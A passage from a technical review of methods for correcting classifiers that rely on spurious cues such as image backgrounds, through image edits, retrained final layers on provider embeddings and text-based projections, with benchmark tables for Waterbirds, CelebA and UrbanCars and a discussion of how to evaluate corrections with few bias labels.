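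FAAP has the advantage in such cases because its perturbation can cover the whole image and does not depend on an outline, but it needs bias labels.

Masking can also show that the cue matters less than the user thought. CLIP is 15.0 points less accurate on animals in unusual surroundings, such as polar bears on dirt, than on the same species in their usual surroundings. When Rubinstein and colleagues replaced the surroundings with grey, 8.5 points of the gap remained, even when they used the true class to help choose the object. They conclude that the photographs in unusual surroundings may be harder to classify for reasons that correcting for the background won't fix.

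### When the edit becomes a cue

Editing an image can leave part of the cue's effect in place or add effects of its own. *Inference Dynamics* measures this error by comparing the classifier's predictions on edited images with its predictions on ideal ones. For Waterbirds and UrbanCars, the researchers could build an ideal version of each image from the original cut-outs, with the same bird or car but without the cue. They then removed the cue from the original image with an editing program, as a user would have to. On a scale where 1 is the distance between the original prediction and the ideal one, the predictions on edited images were still 0.36 from the ideal for Waterbirds and 0.41 for UrbanCars.

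| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy | Accuracy on bias-aligned images |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 75.8 → 85.7% | 98.1 → 93.0% |
| UrbanCars | 47.7 → 63.8% | 98.3 → 90.7% |

Accuracy rose on the bias-conflicting images but fell by 5 to 8 points on the bias-aligned ones. Part of that loss comes from giving up a cue that usually helps, but part seems avoidable, because replacing the cue inside the network, at a layer chosen for each image, kept accuracy on bias-aligned images at about 97% and raised worst-group accuracy to 93.8% and 77.3%. That method requires access to the network's internal activations and a mask of the cue.

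A worse problem arises if the user edits only the images that contain the cue. Suppose most scans of sick patients have a tag, and a program blurs the tag wherever it finds one. The blurred corner now marks the same patients as the tag did. The classifier may ignore the blur if it was never trained on such blurs, but it may also react to anything unusual in that corner. It is safer to apply the same edit to every image, for instance by painting the same grey rectangle over that corner of every scan, whether or not it has a tag.

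### When the provider updates the model

Masks and grey rectangles do not depend on the classifier's parameters, so they should keep removing the cue after the classifier is updated. Learned perturbations might stop working, since they exploit how a particular network reacts to particular pixels. A provider that makes its model more resistant to adversarial attacks could disable FAAP without knowing that anyone uses it.

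Some evidence suggests that perturbations carry over between models. FAAP worked on two services whose models it had not been trained against. Zhang and colleagues' border worked about as well on a second network that differed from the first only in its random starting point. It also carried over to a somewhat different architecture and from hair colour to smiling, with a larger loss of accuracy. The team infers that users could keep the same border when a provider updates its model with new data. However, a new random start on the same data is a much milder change than most updates, and neither team tested a service before and after an update.

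According to the theory behind the border, it works only because the classifier was not trained on images that contain it. If a provider retrains its model on images that customers upload, the model can learn to ignore the border, which is the same in every image and so carries no information, and go back to inferring gender from the face. A user who relies on a learned perturbation should at least make sure that the provider does not train on the altered images, and should repeat the group-by-group test after every update.

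## Training a new classifier on the provider's embeddings

Some providers return embeddings, and the user can train a small classifier on them. The provider's *encoder*, the part of the network that computes the embeddings, stays unchanged. Correcting scores or editing images leaves the old decision rule in place, but a new classifier replaces it, so the user can choose how much weight each feature gets. The user needs a training set with class labels, and the method can only work if the embeddings still contain the feature that defines the class, such as the shape of a bird.

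The encoder may be a general one trained on a large, mixed collection of images, or it may be part of a deployed classifier already trained for the user's task on biased data. The same methods apply to both, but results for the two are not comparable because an encoder trained on the task usually represents the classes better.

### Retraining on balanced groups

A user with bias labels can build a training set with equal numbers of images from every group and fit a new linear classifier to the embeddings. Kirichenko and colleagues introduced this method as deep feature reweighting (DFR). In a balanced set with two classes, the cue agrees with the class half the time, so its vote in Alavi's model is $\log(0.5/0.5)=0$.

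*Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists worst-group accuracies of 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA hair colour for a ResNet-50 with ordinary training on each benchmark. DFR raised them to 92.9% and 88.3%. The embeddings must therefore have contained good information about birds and hair, and most of the problem was in the final layer.

The highest achievable accuracy is lower when the embeddings come from a general encoder. When Basu and colleagues applied DFR to the embeddings of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, worst-group accuracy rose from 38.90% to 74.68% on Waterbirds and from 27.20% to 73.33% on CelebA.

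The smallest group limits how much data DFR can use. A set with 230 blond men, like the calibration set for the Rule Eraser, yields only 920 images once DFR cuts the other three groups to the same size.

### Learning from the old classifier's errors

*ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) uses the old classifier's errors in place of bias labels. It needs embeddings, the old final layer and some class-labelled images that the classifier was not trained on. A user who receives both embeddings and scores can calculate the final layer, because the difference between two log scores is a linear function of the embedding.

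Take all the held-out images that the classifier assigns to "waterbird". Some show waterbirds and some show landbirds, and whatever they have in common, such as water in the background, probably led to the answer. Zheng and colleagues look for it by learning a few directions in the space of embeddings, written as the columns of a matrix $A$. They keep only the part of each embedding $v$ that lies along those directions:

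$$P_A v,\qquad P_A=A(A^{\top}A)^{-1}A^{\top}.$$

They adjust $A$ until the old final layer gives the same answer from this part alone, with a penalty that keeps $P_Av$ close to $v$. Then they retrain the final layer to minimise the ratio

$$\frac{L_{\mathrm{ori}}}{L_{\mathrm{spu}}},$$

where $L_{\mathrm{ori}}$ is the loss on the complete embeddings and $L_{\mathrm{spu}}$ is the loss on the projected ones. The ratio is small when the classifier gets the class right from the complete embedding but not from the shortcut.

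The table gives worst-group accuracies for a ResNet-50 trained on each dataset. The middle row is for a version of DFR that balances only the classes.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA hair colour | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80.3% | 45.6% | 22.0% |
| Last layer retrained, class labels only | 90.3% | 72.2% | 72.7% |
| ShortcutProbe | 90.8% | 83.4% | 75.0% |

On Waterbirds, nearly all of the improvement came from retraining on held-out images, with or without the shortcut penalty. This is probably because Zheng and colleagues retrained on the benchmark's validation images, which show each kind of bird equally often on land and on water. Training on them gives the benefit of balanced backgrounds without any bias labels. CelebA's validation images are about as skewed as its training images, so the 11-point gain there is better evidence for the method. On CheXpert, the improvement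 came with a fall in average accuracy from 90.8% to 79.0%.

Part of the benefit may also come from the penalty itself rather than from finding the right shortcut. On CheXpert, penalizing even randomly chosen directions gave better worst-group accuracy than using no penalty. Using held-out images matters more. On Waterbirds, the method hardly improved on ordinary training when it used the training images instead, because the classifier made too few errors on them.

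*Let Samples Speak* proposes NSF, which uses distances between embeddings instead of the old final layer. If most waterbirds have water behind them, the average waterbird embedding strongly encodes water, and the embedding of a waterbird on land may be closer to the average landbird embedding. NSF puts such images in a minority subset of their class and the rest in a majority subset, then takes the midpoint between the two subsets' average embeddings. It learns to rescale each number in the embedding so that all images of the class move towards this midpoint, and trains a new classifier on equal numbers of minority and majority images.

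In a simple model of the data, the split is correct if

$$(2\rho-1)\,B^2>1,$$

where $\rho$ is the share of bias-aligned images and $B$ is the strength of the cue relative to the real feature. With $\rho=0.95$, $B$ has to exceed about 1.05. NSF therefore misses any cue that is weaker in the embedding than the real feature, although such a cue may also do less harm.

A year later, *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extended this with CHORD, a method that also splits each class using the embeddings of other public encoders, such as CLIP. A cue that is hard to separate in one encoder's embeddings may be obvious in another's. To test each split, CHORD removes the difference between the two subsets from the original embeddings. It counts an image as minority evidence only if the image was closer to another class before the removal and is closest to its own afterwards.

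NSF reached 91.12% on Waterbirds and 84.27% on CelebA, and CHORD reached 93.11% and 89.06%, slightly more than DFR with its bias labels. Both methods learn from the validation images, so their Waterbirds results have the same hidden advantage as ShortcutProbe's. The CelebA result is more convincing. When the researchers replaced the splits from the other encoders with random ones, worst-group accuracy fell to 75.28%. CHORD takes only 14 seconds on CelebA once the embeddings are stored. However, these encoders were all trained on the benchmark, so the figures apply to a deployed classifier that exposes its embeddings, not to a general embedding service.

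### Exaggerating the bias to find it

Basu and colleagues work with general encoders. They put an *adapter*, a small network with one hidden layer of 128 units, between the embeddings and the classifier. The procedure has three steps:

1. Train an adapter and a classifier with a very heavy penalty on large parameters, so that they learn the easy cue and fail on the images that contradict it.
2. Sort the training images into a few clusters according to this adapter's output. For each cluster, calculate the share of images that belong to each class.
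3. Train a second adapter and classifier from scratch, making the task harder for images whose class is rare in their cluster.

In the first step, Basu and colleagues deliberately cause the problem that Sagawa and colleagues ran into when penalising large parameters. To make sure the penalty isn't so heavy that the adapter learns nothing, Basu and colleagues monitor overall training accuracy, which they can measure without bias labels.

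The third step uses an *angular margin*. Let $\theta_k$ be the angle between the adapter's output for an image and the direction that represents class $k$. In training, the logit of class $k$ for an image in cluster $z$ is

$$s\cos(\theta_k+m_k^z),\qquad m_k^z=1-\text{share of class }k\text{ in cluster }z,$$

where $s$ is a scaling factor, often 8. Suppose a cluster consists mostly of birds on land, 90% of them landbirds. The margin is then 0.1 radians for "landbird" and 0.9 for "waterbird". An image at 60 degrees from both class directions would normally get a probability of 50% for each class. With the margins, "waterbird" gets only 0.2%. If the bird is a waterbird, the loss is very large, and training moves the image much closer to the waterbird direction.

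The margins give the common class of each cluster an advantage during training, so learning that advantage from the background would do little to reduce the second adapter's training loss. The user drops the margins for new images, which removes the advantage. The Rule Eraser subtracts a similar advantage after training. Basu and colleagues also add random noise to the margins because some images end up in the wrong cluster.

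These are the worst-group accuracies for the frozen ResNet-18:

| Training on the same embeddings | Waterbirds | CelebA hair colour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38.90% | 27.20% |
| Extra weight for images with a high loss in the biased classifier | 69.78% | 45.56% |
| Extra weight for classes rare in their cluster | 70.16% | 69.40% |
| Same margin for every image | 55.76% | 34.44% |
| Margins set by cluster | 80.29% | 81.61% |

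Average group accuracy also rose, from 76.22% to 84.56% on Waterbirds and from 75.43% to 86.04% on CelebA. The worst-group results are better than DFR's on the same embeddings, although DFR used bias labels. On Coloured MNIST, DFR was better, with 91.39% accuracy against 81.91% on the bias-conflicting digits at the milder of the two bias strengths.

How much the exaggeration helps depends on the dataset. Without any penalty in the first step, the method reached 78.33% on CelebA but only 39.88% on Waterbirds, about the same as ordinary training. An adapter that fits every training image probably groups them by class, so no class is rare in its cluster. To save time, a user can skip the first adapter and cluster the provider's embeddings directly, which gave 74.92% on Waterbirds and 80.52% on CelebA, though the full method took only about a minute on Waterbirds and 13 minutes on CelebA.

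Contrastive Adapter, an older method for frozen encoders, uses a contrastive loss, which pulls the embeddings of some pairs of images together and pushes others apart. It was much slower and did worse with the ResNet-18, reaching 67.57% and 78.37%. With CLIP embeddings, the two methods were about equal on CelebA, at 90.5%, and Contrastive Adapter did slightly better on Waterbirds.

### What PLD-Debias changes

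*Rank-Guided Pseudo-Bias Learning for Robust Black-Box Adaptation* (2026) keeps the plan of Basu and colleagues but changes the first and last steps. The method, PLD-Debias, exaggerates the bias by rewarding the first adapter for producing numbers that are strongly correlated with each other. If $C_{ij}$ is the correlation between the $i$-th and $j$-th numbers across a batch of images, training adds the term

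$$-\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i} C_{ij}^2$$

to the usual loss. Highly correlated numbers can represent only a few independent patterns, and the adapter tends to keep those that are easy to learn and predict the class well. In biased data, these are often the spurious cues. The method then clusters the images and treats the clusters as inferred bias labels. The final training combines the margins of Basu and colleagues with a contrastive loss that uses the inferred labels.

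According to *Rank-Guided Pseudo-Bias Learning*, this improves worst-group accuracy by 3 to 5 points over earlier black-box methods, and the inferred bias labels agree with the true ones more than 90% of the time. The accuracy gain is more informative than the label agreement, because labelling every waterbird "water" and every landbird "land" in the Waterbirds training data would match the true backgrounds 95% of the time without identifying any bias-conflicting images. The share of bias-conflicting images labelled correctly is a better test of whether the inferred labels can be reused, for example in the Rule Eraser.

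### Describing the cue in words

CLIP has a text encoder as well as an image encoder, so a user can describe a cue in words and look for it in the image embeddings. RoboShot and PRISM both prompt a language model with the class names to get attributes that might mislead a classifier. RoboShot turns these attributes into directions in embedding space and uses them to adjust each image's embedding. PRISM generates descriptions of scenes in which the class and the attribute vary independently, such as a waterbird on a lake and a waterbird in a forest. It then learns a projection that makes the embeddings of two descriptions similar if they differ only in the attribute.

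A simpler version, PRISM-mini, just removes the direction of the attribute. If $u$ is that direction, scaled to length 1, the corrected embedding is

$$x'=x-(x\cdot u)\,u.$$

None of this requires bias labels or images, but the provider has to offer a text encoder that matches the image encoder, and someone has to name the spurious cue correctly.

Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, tested these methods on UrbanCars, where both the background and a second object are misleading. They corrected CLIP embeddings with each method and trained the same kind of linear classifier on the corrected embeddings. To check whether bad suggestions from the language model were hurting the results, they also gave PRISM and PRISM-mini expert-written descriptions of both misleading cues.

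| Correction | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.87% | 38.71% |
| RoboShot | 72.40% | 8.06% |
| PRISM | 61.49% | 3.23% |
| PRISM, true cues named | 67.94% | 17.74% |
| PRISM-mini | 73.79% | 11.29% |
| PRISM-mini, true cues named | 76.61% | 20.97% |

The main results table gives the overall accuracy without correction as 81.18%, but the supplement gives 83.87%, which fits the gap stated in the text. The percentages are consistent with groups of 62 images, so the worst group had 24 correct answers without correction, 2 with PRISM, and 11 with PRISM and the true cues. Even with such small groups, chance is unlikely to explain differences this large.

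Naming the cues helped, so the language model's suggestions were part of the problem. Mertia and colleagues point out that a language model can predict that city cars appear on city streets, but is unlikely to suggest an object that researchers pasted into the pictures. The rest of the failure must come from the correction itself. Mertia and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of 0.58 between the text directions of the two cues. Removing one direction completely would leave about 81% of the length of the other, and the classifier could rely on what remains.

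That explanation works best when the user names only one cue. When PRISM was given both cues, overall accuracy was still 16 points below the uncorrected classifier's, which suggests that the projection also removed information about the cars. The class names may have contributed, because a direction that separates "urban" from "country" scenes in text could easily resemble the one that separates "urban car" from "country car".

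Text corrections look better for users who have no training images and classify by comparing an image with class descriptions. In this setting, CLIP's worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 0% without correction, 1.61% with PRISM and 30.65% when PRISM was given the true cues. FairerCLIP reached 58.06%, but it needs a person to name the cue. SEM reached 61.29% without needing this, because it suppresses the parts of the text embeddings that respond to all kinds of descriptions and not specifically to the class.

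Text can also replace the balanced training images. *TLDR* (Park, Jeong and Moon, 2025) retrains the last layer of an image classifier on text written with a language model. A linear projection connects CLIP's embeddings to the classifier's, so the classifier doesn't need a text encoder. Text is much easier to balance than photographs, since a program can write as many descriptions of waterbirds in forests as on lakes. Park and colleagues report results competitive with retraining on group-balanced images. They also found that checking whether CLIP and the classifier represent the generated words properly improved the correction.

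### Separating similar images of different classes

Mertia and colleagues propose an alternative that needs only image embeddings and class labels. It starts from pairs of images that belong to different classes but have very similar embeddings. In the UrbanCars training data, 18.1% of all 16 million cross-class pairs share the background, the second object or both, compared with 94.8% of the 986 most similar pairs. A city car and a country car that both stand on a city street can have more similar embeddings than two city cars in different places.

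The method learns a single matrix $W$ that transforms every embedding. Let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity of images $i$ and $j$ after the transformation, $\mathcal P$ the set of very similar pairs from different classes, and $\mathcal Q$ a set of dissimilar pairs from the same class. Training minimises

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal P}\big[s_{ij}-m_{\mathrm{push}}\big]_+ \;+\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal Q|}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal Q}\big[m_{\mathrm{pull}}-s_{ij}\big]_+,$$

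where $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. The first sum pushes pairs from different classes apart until their similarity drops to $m_{\mathrm{push}}$. The second pulls pairs from the same class together until their similarity reaches $m_{\mathrm{pull}}$. Two images with the same background can only move apart if $W$ strengthens some other difference between them, ideally the car. The user then trains an ordinary linear classifier on the transformed embeddings.

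On UrbanCars, worst-group accuracy rose from 38.71% to 81.18%, and overall accuracy rose to 90.59%. Both parts of the loss were necessary. In single runs, pushing alone gave 48.39%, pulling alone gave 6.45%, and the two together gave 83.87%.

The advantage over PRISM is smaller when there is only one cue. The table gives worst-group accuracies with a trained linear classifier. The task in BAR is to recognise actions, with place as the cue, and the task in BFFHQ is to tell young faces from old ones, with a demographic cue. The BAR and BFFHQ figures are for the strongest bias that Mertia and colleagues tested.

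| Benchmark | No correction | PRISM | Separating similar pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| UrbanCars | 38.71% | 3.23% | 81.18% |
| Waterbirds | 73.67% | 64.79% | 80.01% |
| BAR | 70.42% | 81.69% | 83.10% |
| BFFHQ | 78.00% | 83.20% | 84.00% |

The BAR percentages are consistent with a group of 71 images, in which PRISM and the new method differ by one image. So a description in words can work well for a single, familiar cue, but it made results worse on Waterbirds and much worse on UrbanCars.

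Separating pairs works only if the training set contains bias-conflicting images, because two images from different classes can share a cue only if at least one of them is bias-conflicting. The most similar pairs may also be similar for legitimate reasons. Two species of gull look alike on any background, and pushing them apart does not reduce the classifier's reliance on the background. In UrbanCars, the researchers could use bias labels to confirm that the selected pairs shared a cue. Someone without labels can at least look at a few dozen of the pairs.

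### Choosing a better encoder

Changing the encoder can do more than any of these corrections. In single runs on UrbanCars, Mertia and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the embeddings of three encoders, with and without their method:

| Encoder | Worst-group accuracy, no correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 38.71% | 83.87% |
| SigLIP | 62.90% | 87.10% |
| DINOv3 | 80.65% | 83.87% |

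Switching from CLIP to DINOv3 without any correction helped nearly as much as correcting CLIP. Correcting DINOv3 too added 3.2 points, which is two images in a group of 62. DINOv3 was trained on images alone and has no text encoder, so RoboShot and PRISM cannot correct it.

Basu and colleagues had found the same on Waterbirds with ViT-H, a large encoder. When they removed every bias-conflicting image from the Waterbirds training set, a classifier on ViT-H embeddings still reached a worst-group accuracy of 80.06%, compared with 18.22% for one on ResNet-18 embeddings. Correction slightly lowered ViT-H's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, from 91.1% to 89.17%. On CelebA hair colour, however, the margin method raised it from 6.71% to 62.93%, and Contrastive Adapter reached 82.23%. An encoder's reputation or size is therefore a poor guide to whether it needs correction, and the user has to test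 it on the task at hand.

To test where the bias comes from, Basu and colleagues trained one encoder to recognise gender and another to recognise smiles, then used each to classify hair colour. When hair colour and gender were correlated in the hair data, worst-group accuracy was 6.48% with the gender encoder and 46.28% with the smile encoder. With balanced hair data, the gender encoder reached 43.33%. A bias in the encoder was most harmful when the user's own data had the same bias. But average group accuracy was only 53% to 58%, barely better than guessing, so the experiment is weak support for a general rule.

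Trying several encoders is easy because each test requires only a linear classifier, but comparing them properly requires some images with bias labels. Without such labels, Basu and colleagues suggest checking the gap between training and validation accuracy, which was 25 points for the ResNet-18 on Waterbirds. Like the audits in Multiaccuracy Boost, this check depends on having plenty of bias-conflicting images in the validation set.

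### How the developers chose the settings

The developers of these methods had to choose settings, such as the number of clusters or the size of a margin, and some relied on bias labels to do so, directly or indirectly:

| Method | How the developers chose the settings | Use of bias labels |
|---|---|---|
| DFR | On validation images with bias labels | Direct, also in training |
| ShortcutProbe | By the lowest accuracy in any class on held-out images | None, but the Waterbirds images are balanced |
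| CHORD | Fixed values and the last training step | None reported |
| Basu and colleagues | By accuracy on a validation set with equal groups | Indirect, to build the set |
| PLD-Debias | By validation accuracy, with margin settings from Basu and colleagues | Indirect, through those margin settings |
| RoboShot and PRISM, as tested on UrbanCars | Best configuration that Mertia and colleagues found | Unclear, since they do not name the criterion |
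| Separating similar pairs | On a held-out validation set | Unclear for the same reason |

Published comparisons can also differ on whether a method's settings depended on bias labels. Just Train Twice (JTT), an older method, retrains a network with extra weight on the images it misclassified. *Let Samples Speak* lists JTT as using no bias labels for validation, while *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, by many of the same researchers, lists it as using them. Yet both give identical results for JTT, including a worst-group accuracy of 81.1% on CelebA. When Zheng and colleagues ran JTT without bias labels and chose its settings by the lowest accuracy in any class, it reached 40.6%, worse than ordinary training. Their set-up differed in other ways too, but the 40-point gap is larger than most of the improvements in this section.

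## Testing whether the correction worked

A user can learn a correction without bias labels but needs some to find out whether it worked, because accuracy on a class can rise even when the correction fails. CelebA's test set has 2,660 blond people, of whom only 180 are men. Suppose a correction raises accuracy on the blond class from 81% to 93%. Accuracy may have risen from 84% to 93% for blond women and from 46% to 86% for blond men. But accuracy on the class would also be 93% if it had risen to 96% for the women and stayed at 46% for the men.

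### How many images to label

If a classifier gets a share $p$ of $n$ randomly chosen images from a group right, the 95% margin of error is about

$$m=1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For 180 blond men and an accuracy of 86%, the margin is 5 points, so the true accuracy is probably between 81% and 91%. Solving for $n$ gives the sample size for a chosen margin:

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}.$$

| Margin | Images per group, if accuracy is about 86% | Images per group, if accuracy could be anything |
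|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 46 | 96 |
| ±5 points | 185 | 384 |
| ±3 points | 514 | 1,067 |

The hair task has four groups, so a rough test takes fewer than 200 labelled images and a fairly precise one about 740. The formula fails for very small samples and for accuracies near 100%. If the classifier gets 20 out of 20 images right, the formula gives a margin of error of zero, but the true accuracy could still be as low as 83%. An exact binomial interval avoids this problem, and any statistics package can compute one.

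Finding the images can take more work than labelling them. Blond men are 0.9% of the test set, so a user labelling images at random would have to check about 20,000 to find 185. A user who already has class labels needs to check only the blond people, of whom 6.8% are men, or about 2,700 images. A gender classifier could narrow the search further, but the blond men it misses may not be typical of the group. To allow for this, the user can also label a random sample of the images it rejected and give any blond men among them extra weight.

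Showing that a correction helped takes fewer images than measuring accuracy precisely. The user runs the classifier with and without the correction on the same images and looks only at the answers that changed. If the correction had no real effect, each change would be as likely to introduce an error as to fix one, and six changes would all go the same way only about 3% of the time. If accuracy on blond men really rises from 46% to 86%, a sample of 25 should contain about ten corrected errors, more than enough to show the improvement. Detecting a 7-point loss in another group takes at least 100 images from that group.

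Measured worst-group accuracy also tends to be too low, because it is the lowest of several noisy figures. If the true accuracy is 85% in each of eight groups of 125 images, the group sizes in the larger version of the UrbanCars test set, the lowest measured accuracy will be about 80.5% on average. Choosing the best of many corrections, however, makes the chosen one look better than it is. The final test therefore needs images that the user has not used for calibration or for choosing between corrections.

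If nobody can supply bias labels, edited images can partly replace them. Alavi proves an upper limit on the error rate for images in which an edit has changed the cue. Let $e$ be the ordinary error rate, $\Gamma$ the share of edited images on which the classifier changes its answer, and $\delta$ the share of edits that accidentally alter the class, for example by painting over the bird. Apart from an allowance for sampling error, the limit is

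$$e+\frac{\Gamma}{1-\delta}.$$

With 5%, 4% and 6%, the limit comes to 9.3%. Someone has to inspect a sample of the edits to estimate $\delta$, but doesn't have to record backgrounds. The proof assumes that the surviving edits are not a biased selection of the images. In Alavi's tests on composite bird photographs, the limit held in all 20 cases but was loose, at 7.8% to 8.9% when the measured error was below 2%. It doesn't cover cues that no edit changes, or a group in which the cue always points to the wrong class, so it cannot replace worst-group accuracy.

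### Which figure should decide

The next table shows a hypothetical correction on the real CelebA test groups. The accuracies before correction are close to those *Just Train Twice* (2021) reports for ordinary training.

| Group | Images | Before | After | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark-haired women | 9,767 | 96% | 91% | −488 |
| Dark-haired men | 7,535 | 99% | 92% | −527 |
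| Blond women | 2,480 | 84% | 93% | +223 |
| Blond men | 180 | 46% | 86% | +72 |

Average group accuracy rises from 81.3% to 90.5%, but ordinary average accuracy falls from 95.2% to 91.6%, so the corrected classifier makes about 720 more mistakes overall.

Ordinary accuracy is the right guide if the images after deployment have the same mix as the test set and all mistakes are equally bad. Under those conditions, the correction is a bad idea. Among men, it raises accuracy by 40 points on those with blond hair and lowers it by 7 points on those with dark hair. The gains and losses balance when the share $q$ of men who are blond satisfies $40q=7(1-q)$, or about 15%, but only 2.3% of the men in the test set are blond.

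However, mistakes rarely do equal harm. If the class were a disease instead of a hair colour, the correction would avoid 295 missed cases and add 1,015 false alarms. It would be worthwhile if a missed case did at least 3.4 times as much harm as a false alarm, or 7.3 times for men alone. Average group accuracy also weights mistakes unequally, and few users would deliberately choose its weights. On this test set, a mistake about a blond man counts 54 times as much as one about a dark-haired woman, because there are 54 times as many dark-haired women as blond men.

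Group accuracies also don't show how often a positive answer is correct. Before the correction, 52% of the men the classifier labels blond are blond. Afterwards only 20% are, because the 8% of dark-haired men it misclassifies far outnumber all the blond men. *Change is Hard* (2023), which compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets, also found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision (the share of predictions for a class that are correct) in their worst class.

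Accuracy in the rarest group can also be misleading by itself. *Are Bias Mitigation Techniques for Deep Learning Effective?* (2021) reports an attempt to reproduce the published results of Learning from Failure that reached 86% accuracy on the rarest group but low accuracy on the others. A reasonable procedure is to set a minimum accuracy for every group, reject any correction that misses it, and choose among the rest by the expected harm from their mistakes.

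The correction is arguably unfair to dark-haired men, whose accuracy falls from 99% to 92%, but their loss at least makes the blond men's gain possible. The objection is much stronger when nobody gains. Philosophers use the term *levelling down* for reducing an inequality by making the better-off worse off without helping anyone else. The calibrated correction of Pleiss and colleagues does this by design. A smaller equalized-odds gap can come from levelling down or from a real improvement, so the user has to compare each group's accuracy before and after the correction.

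When the stakes are high, a correction that harms some people can be hard to justify even if it helps others. A patient whom the old classifier would have diagnosed correctly can fairly complain if the new one gets it wrong. Having a person check the images on which the correction changes the answer can avoid much of this conflict. In the example, that is about 1,300 images, or 6.6% of the total, assuming all the changes within a group go in the same direction.

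### Choosing settings without bias labels

The user chooses a correction's settings by trying several values on held-out images and keeping the one that scores best on a chosen measure. Ordinary accuracy is a poor measure when the held-out images have the same spurious correlation as the training data, and in the example it would lead the user to apply no correction.

*Just Train Twice* measured how much worse three methods perform when their settings are chosen by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy. The methods need no bias labels during training, but choosing settings by worst-group accuracy requires bias labels on the validation images. One of the methods, CVaR DRO, concentrates training on the images with the highest loss. The figures are worst-group accuracies on the test set.

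| Method | Waterbirds, chosen by average | Waterbirds, chosen by worst group | CelebA, chosen by average | CelebA, chosen by worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

Without bias labels for choosing the settings, all three methods did worse than ordinary training with settings chosen by worst-group accuracy (72.6% and 47.2%). The 40.6% also helps explain the puzzle about JTT in the previous section. Zheng and colleagues list the same figure for JTT without bias labels, so they probably took it from this table. If so, it comes from settings chosen by average accuracy, not by the worst class. *SAGE* (2026) also lists 40.6%, but seems to combine two different models in that row, because the average accuracy beside it, 88.0%, belongs to the version with 81.1%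 in *Just Train Twice*.

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison with seven methods on two image and two text benchmarks. Average worst-group accuracy was 10 to 24 points lower, depending on the method, when the validation set had no bias labels. With those labels, ordinary training reached 79.7% on CelebA and JTT reached 75.6%. *Just Train Twice* had reported a 34-point advantage for JTT, also with settings chosen by worst-group accuracy. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of settings for every method, including ordinary training, so much of the published advantage may come from a less thorough search of the baseline's settings.

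In *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) measure the loss from choosing settings by average accuracy. Their measure, the *price of unawareness*, is the best worst-group accuracy of any setting divided by the worst-group accuracy of the setting with the best average. For Learning from Failure on CelebA, the ratio was 1.68, or about 67% against 40%. For JTT, it was 1.36 on Waterbirds and 1.25 on CelebA. They also found that average accuracy can mislead during training, because accuracy on bias-aligned images falls for a while as a network learns to stop relying on the background. A program that stops training when average accuracy drops will stop before the network has finished learning this.

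Many papers make this dependence hard to see. Of the four earlier studies that Lee and colleagues examined, three did not state how they chose their settings, and the fourth used a validation set with equal numbers of bias-aligned and bias-conflicting images. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) states that it selected the final version of every model by worst-group accuracy, even for methods that use no bias labels in training. This makes the comparison between methods fair, but a user without labels should expect lower accuracy.

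The best simple substitute for worst-group accuracy is worst-class accuracy, which needs only class labels. *Change is Hard* compared several rules for when to stop training and measured how much worst-group accuracy each one lost relative to the best possible stopping point.

| Rule | CelebA | CheXpert | Average over six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy in the worst class | −5.0 | −0.4 | −1.8 |
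| Highest class-balanced accuracy | −4.4 | −1.3 | −2.7 |
| Highest overall accuracy | −18.6 | −30.9 | −15.0 |

In the CelebA example, worst-class accuracy rises from 81% to 91%, so the correction would pass this rule. The rule works here because the group with the most errors belongs to the rarer class. But the failed correction at the start of this section would also pass, even though it helped blond women and left blond men at 46%.

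*Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (2023) replaces the missing bias labels with the predictions of a deliberately biased classifier. For $K$ classes, the score of a candidate model is

$$\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{y}\sum_{y'}\mathrm{Acc}(y,y'),$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}(y,y')$ is the candidate's accuracy on images of class $y$ that the biased classifier assigns to class $y'$. Blond people whom the biased classifier calls dark-haired then count as much as those it recognises. Someone correcting a vendor's classifier might be tempted to use that classifier as the biased one. However, with two classes the uncorrected classifier would then always score exactly 50%, since it is right on two of the four sets of images and wrong on the other two. Almost any lower threshold would look like an improvement.

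A few bias labels are a much better solution. JTT kept a worst-group accuracy of 86.9% on Waterbirds when the researchers chose its settings using 119 labelled images, but fell to 76.0% with half as many. On CelebA, 993 images were enough for 82.2%, although a random sample of that size contains only about nine blond men. That is far too few to measure accuracy, but evidently can be enough to rule out very bad settings. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reached 89.8% on Waterbirds using about 60 labelled images as a reference for weighting the training data. Its method also did well without bias labels, but the researchers attribute this to validation images that resembled the test set, which users cannot count on having.

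### When suppressing one cue strengthens another

Li and colleagues found that training a classifier to ignore one cue can make it do worse when a different cue is misleading, which they call a Whac-A-Mole dilemma. Their clearest evidence comes from classifiers trained on the UrbanCars dataset with group DRO, which uses bias labels to reduce the loss in the worst group. They provided labels for the background, the second object, or both. The table shows accuracy by which cue disagrees with the car, calculated from the gaps they report.

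| Bias labels in training | Only background disagrees | Only object disagrees | Both disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Background | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Object | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| Both | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |

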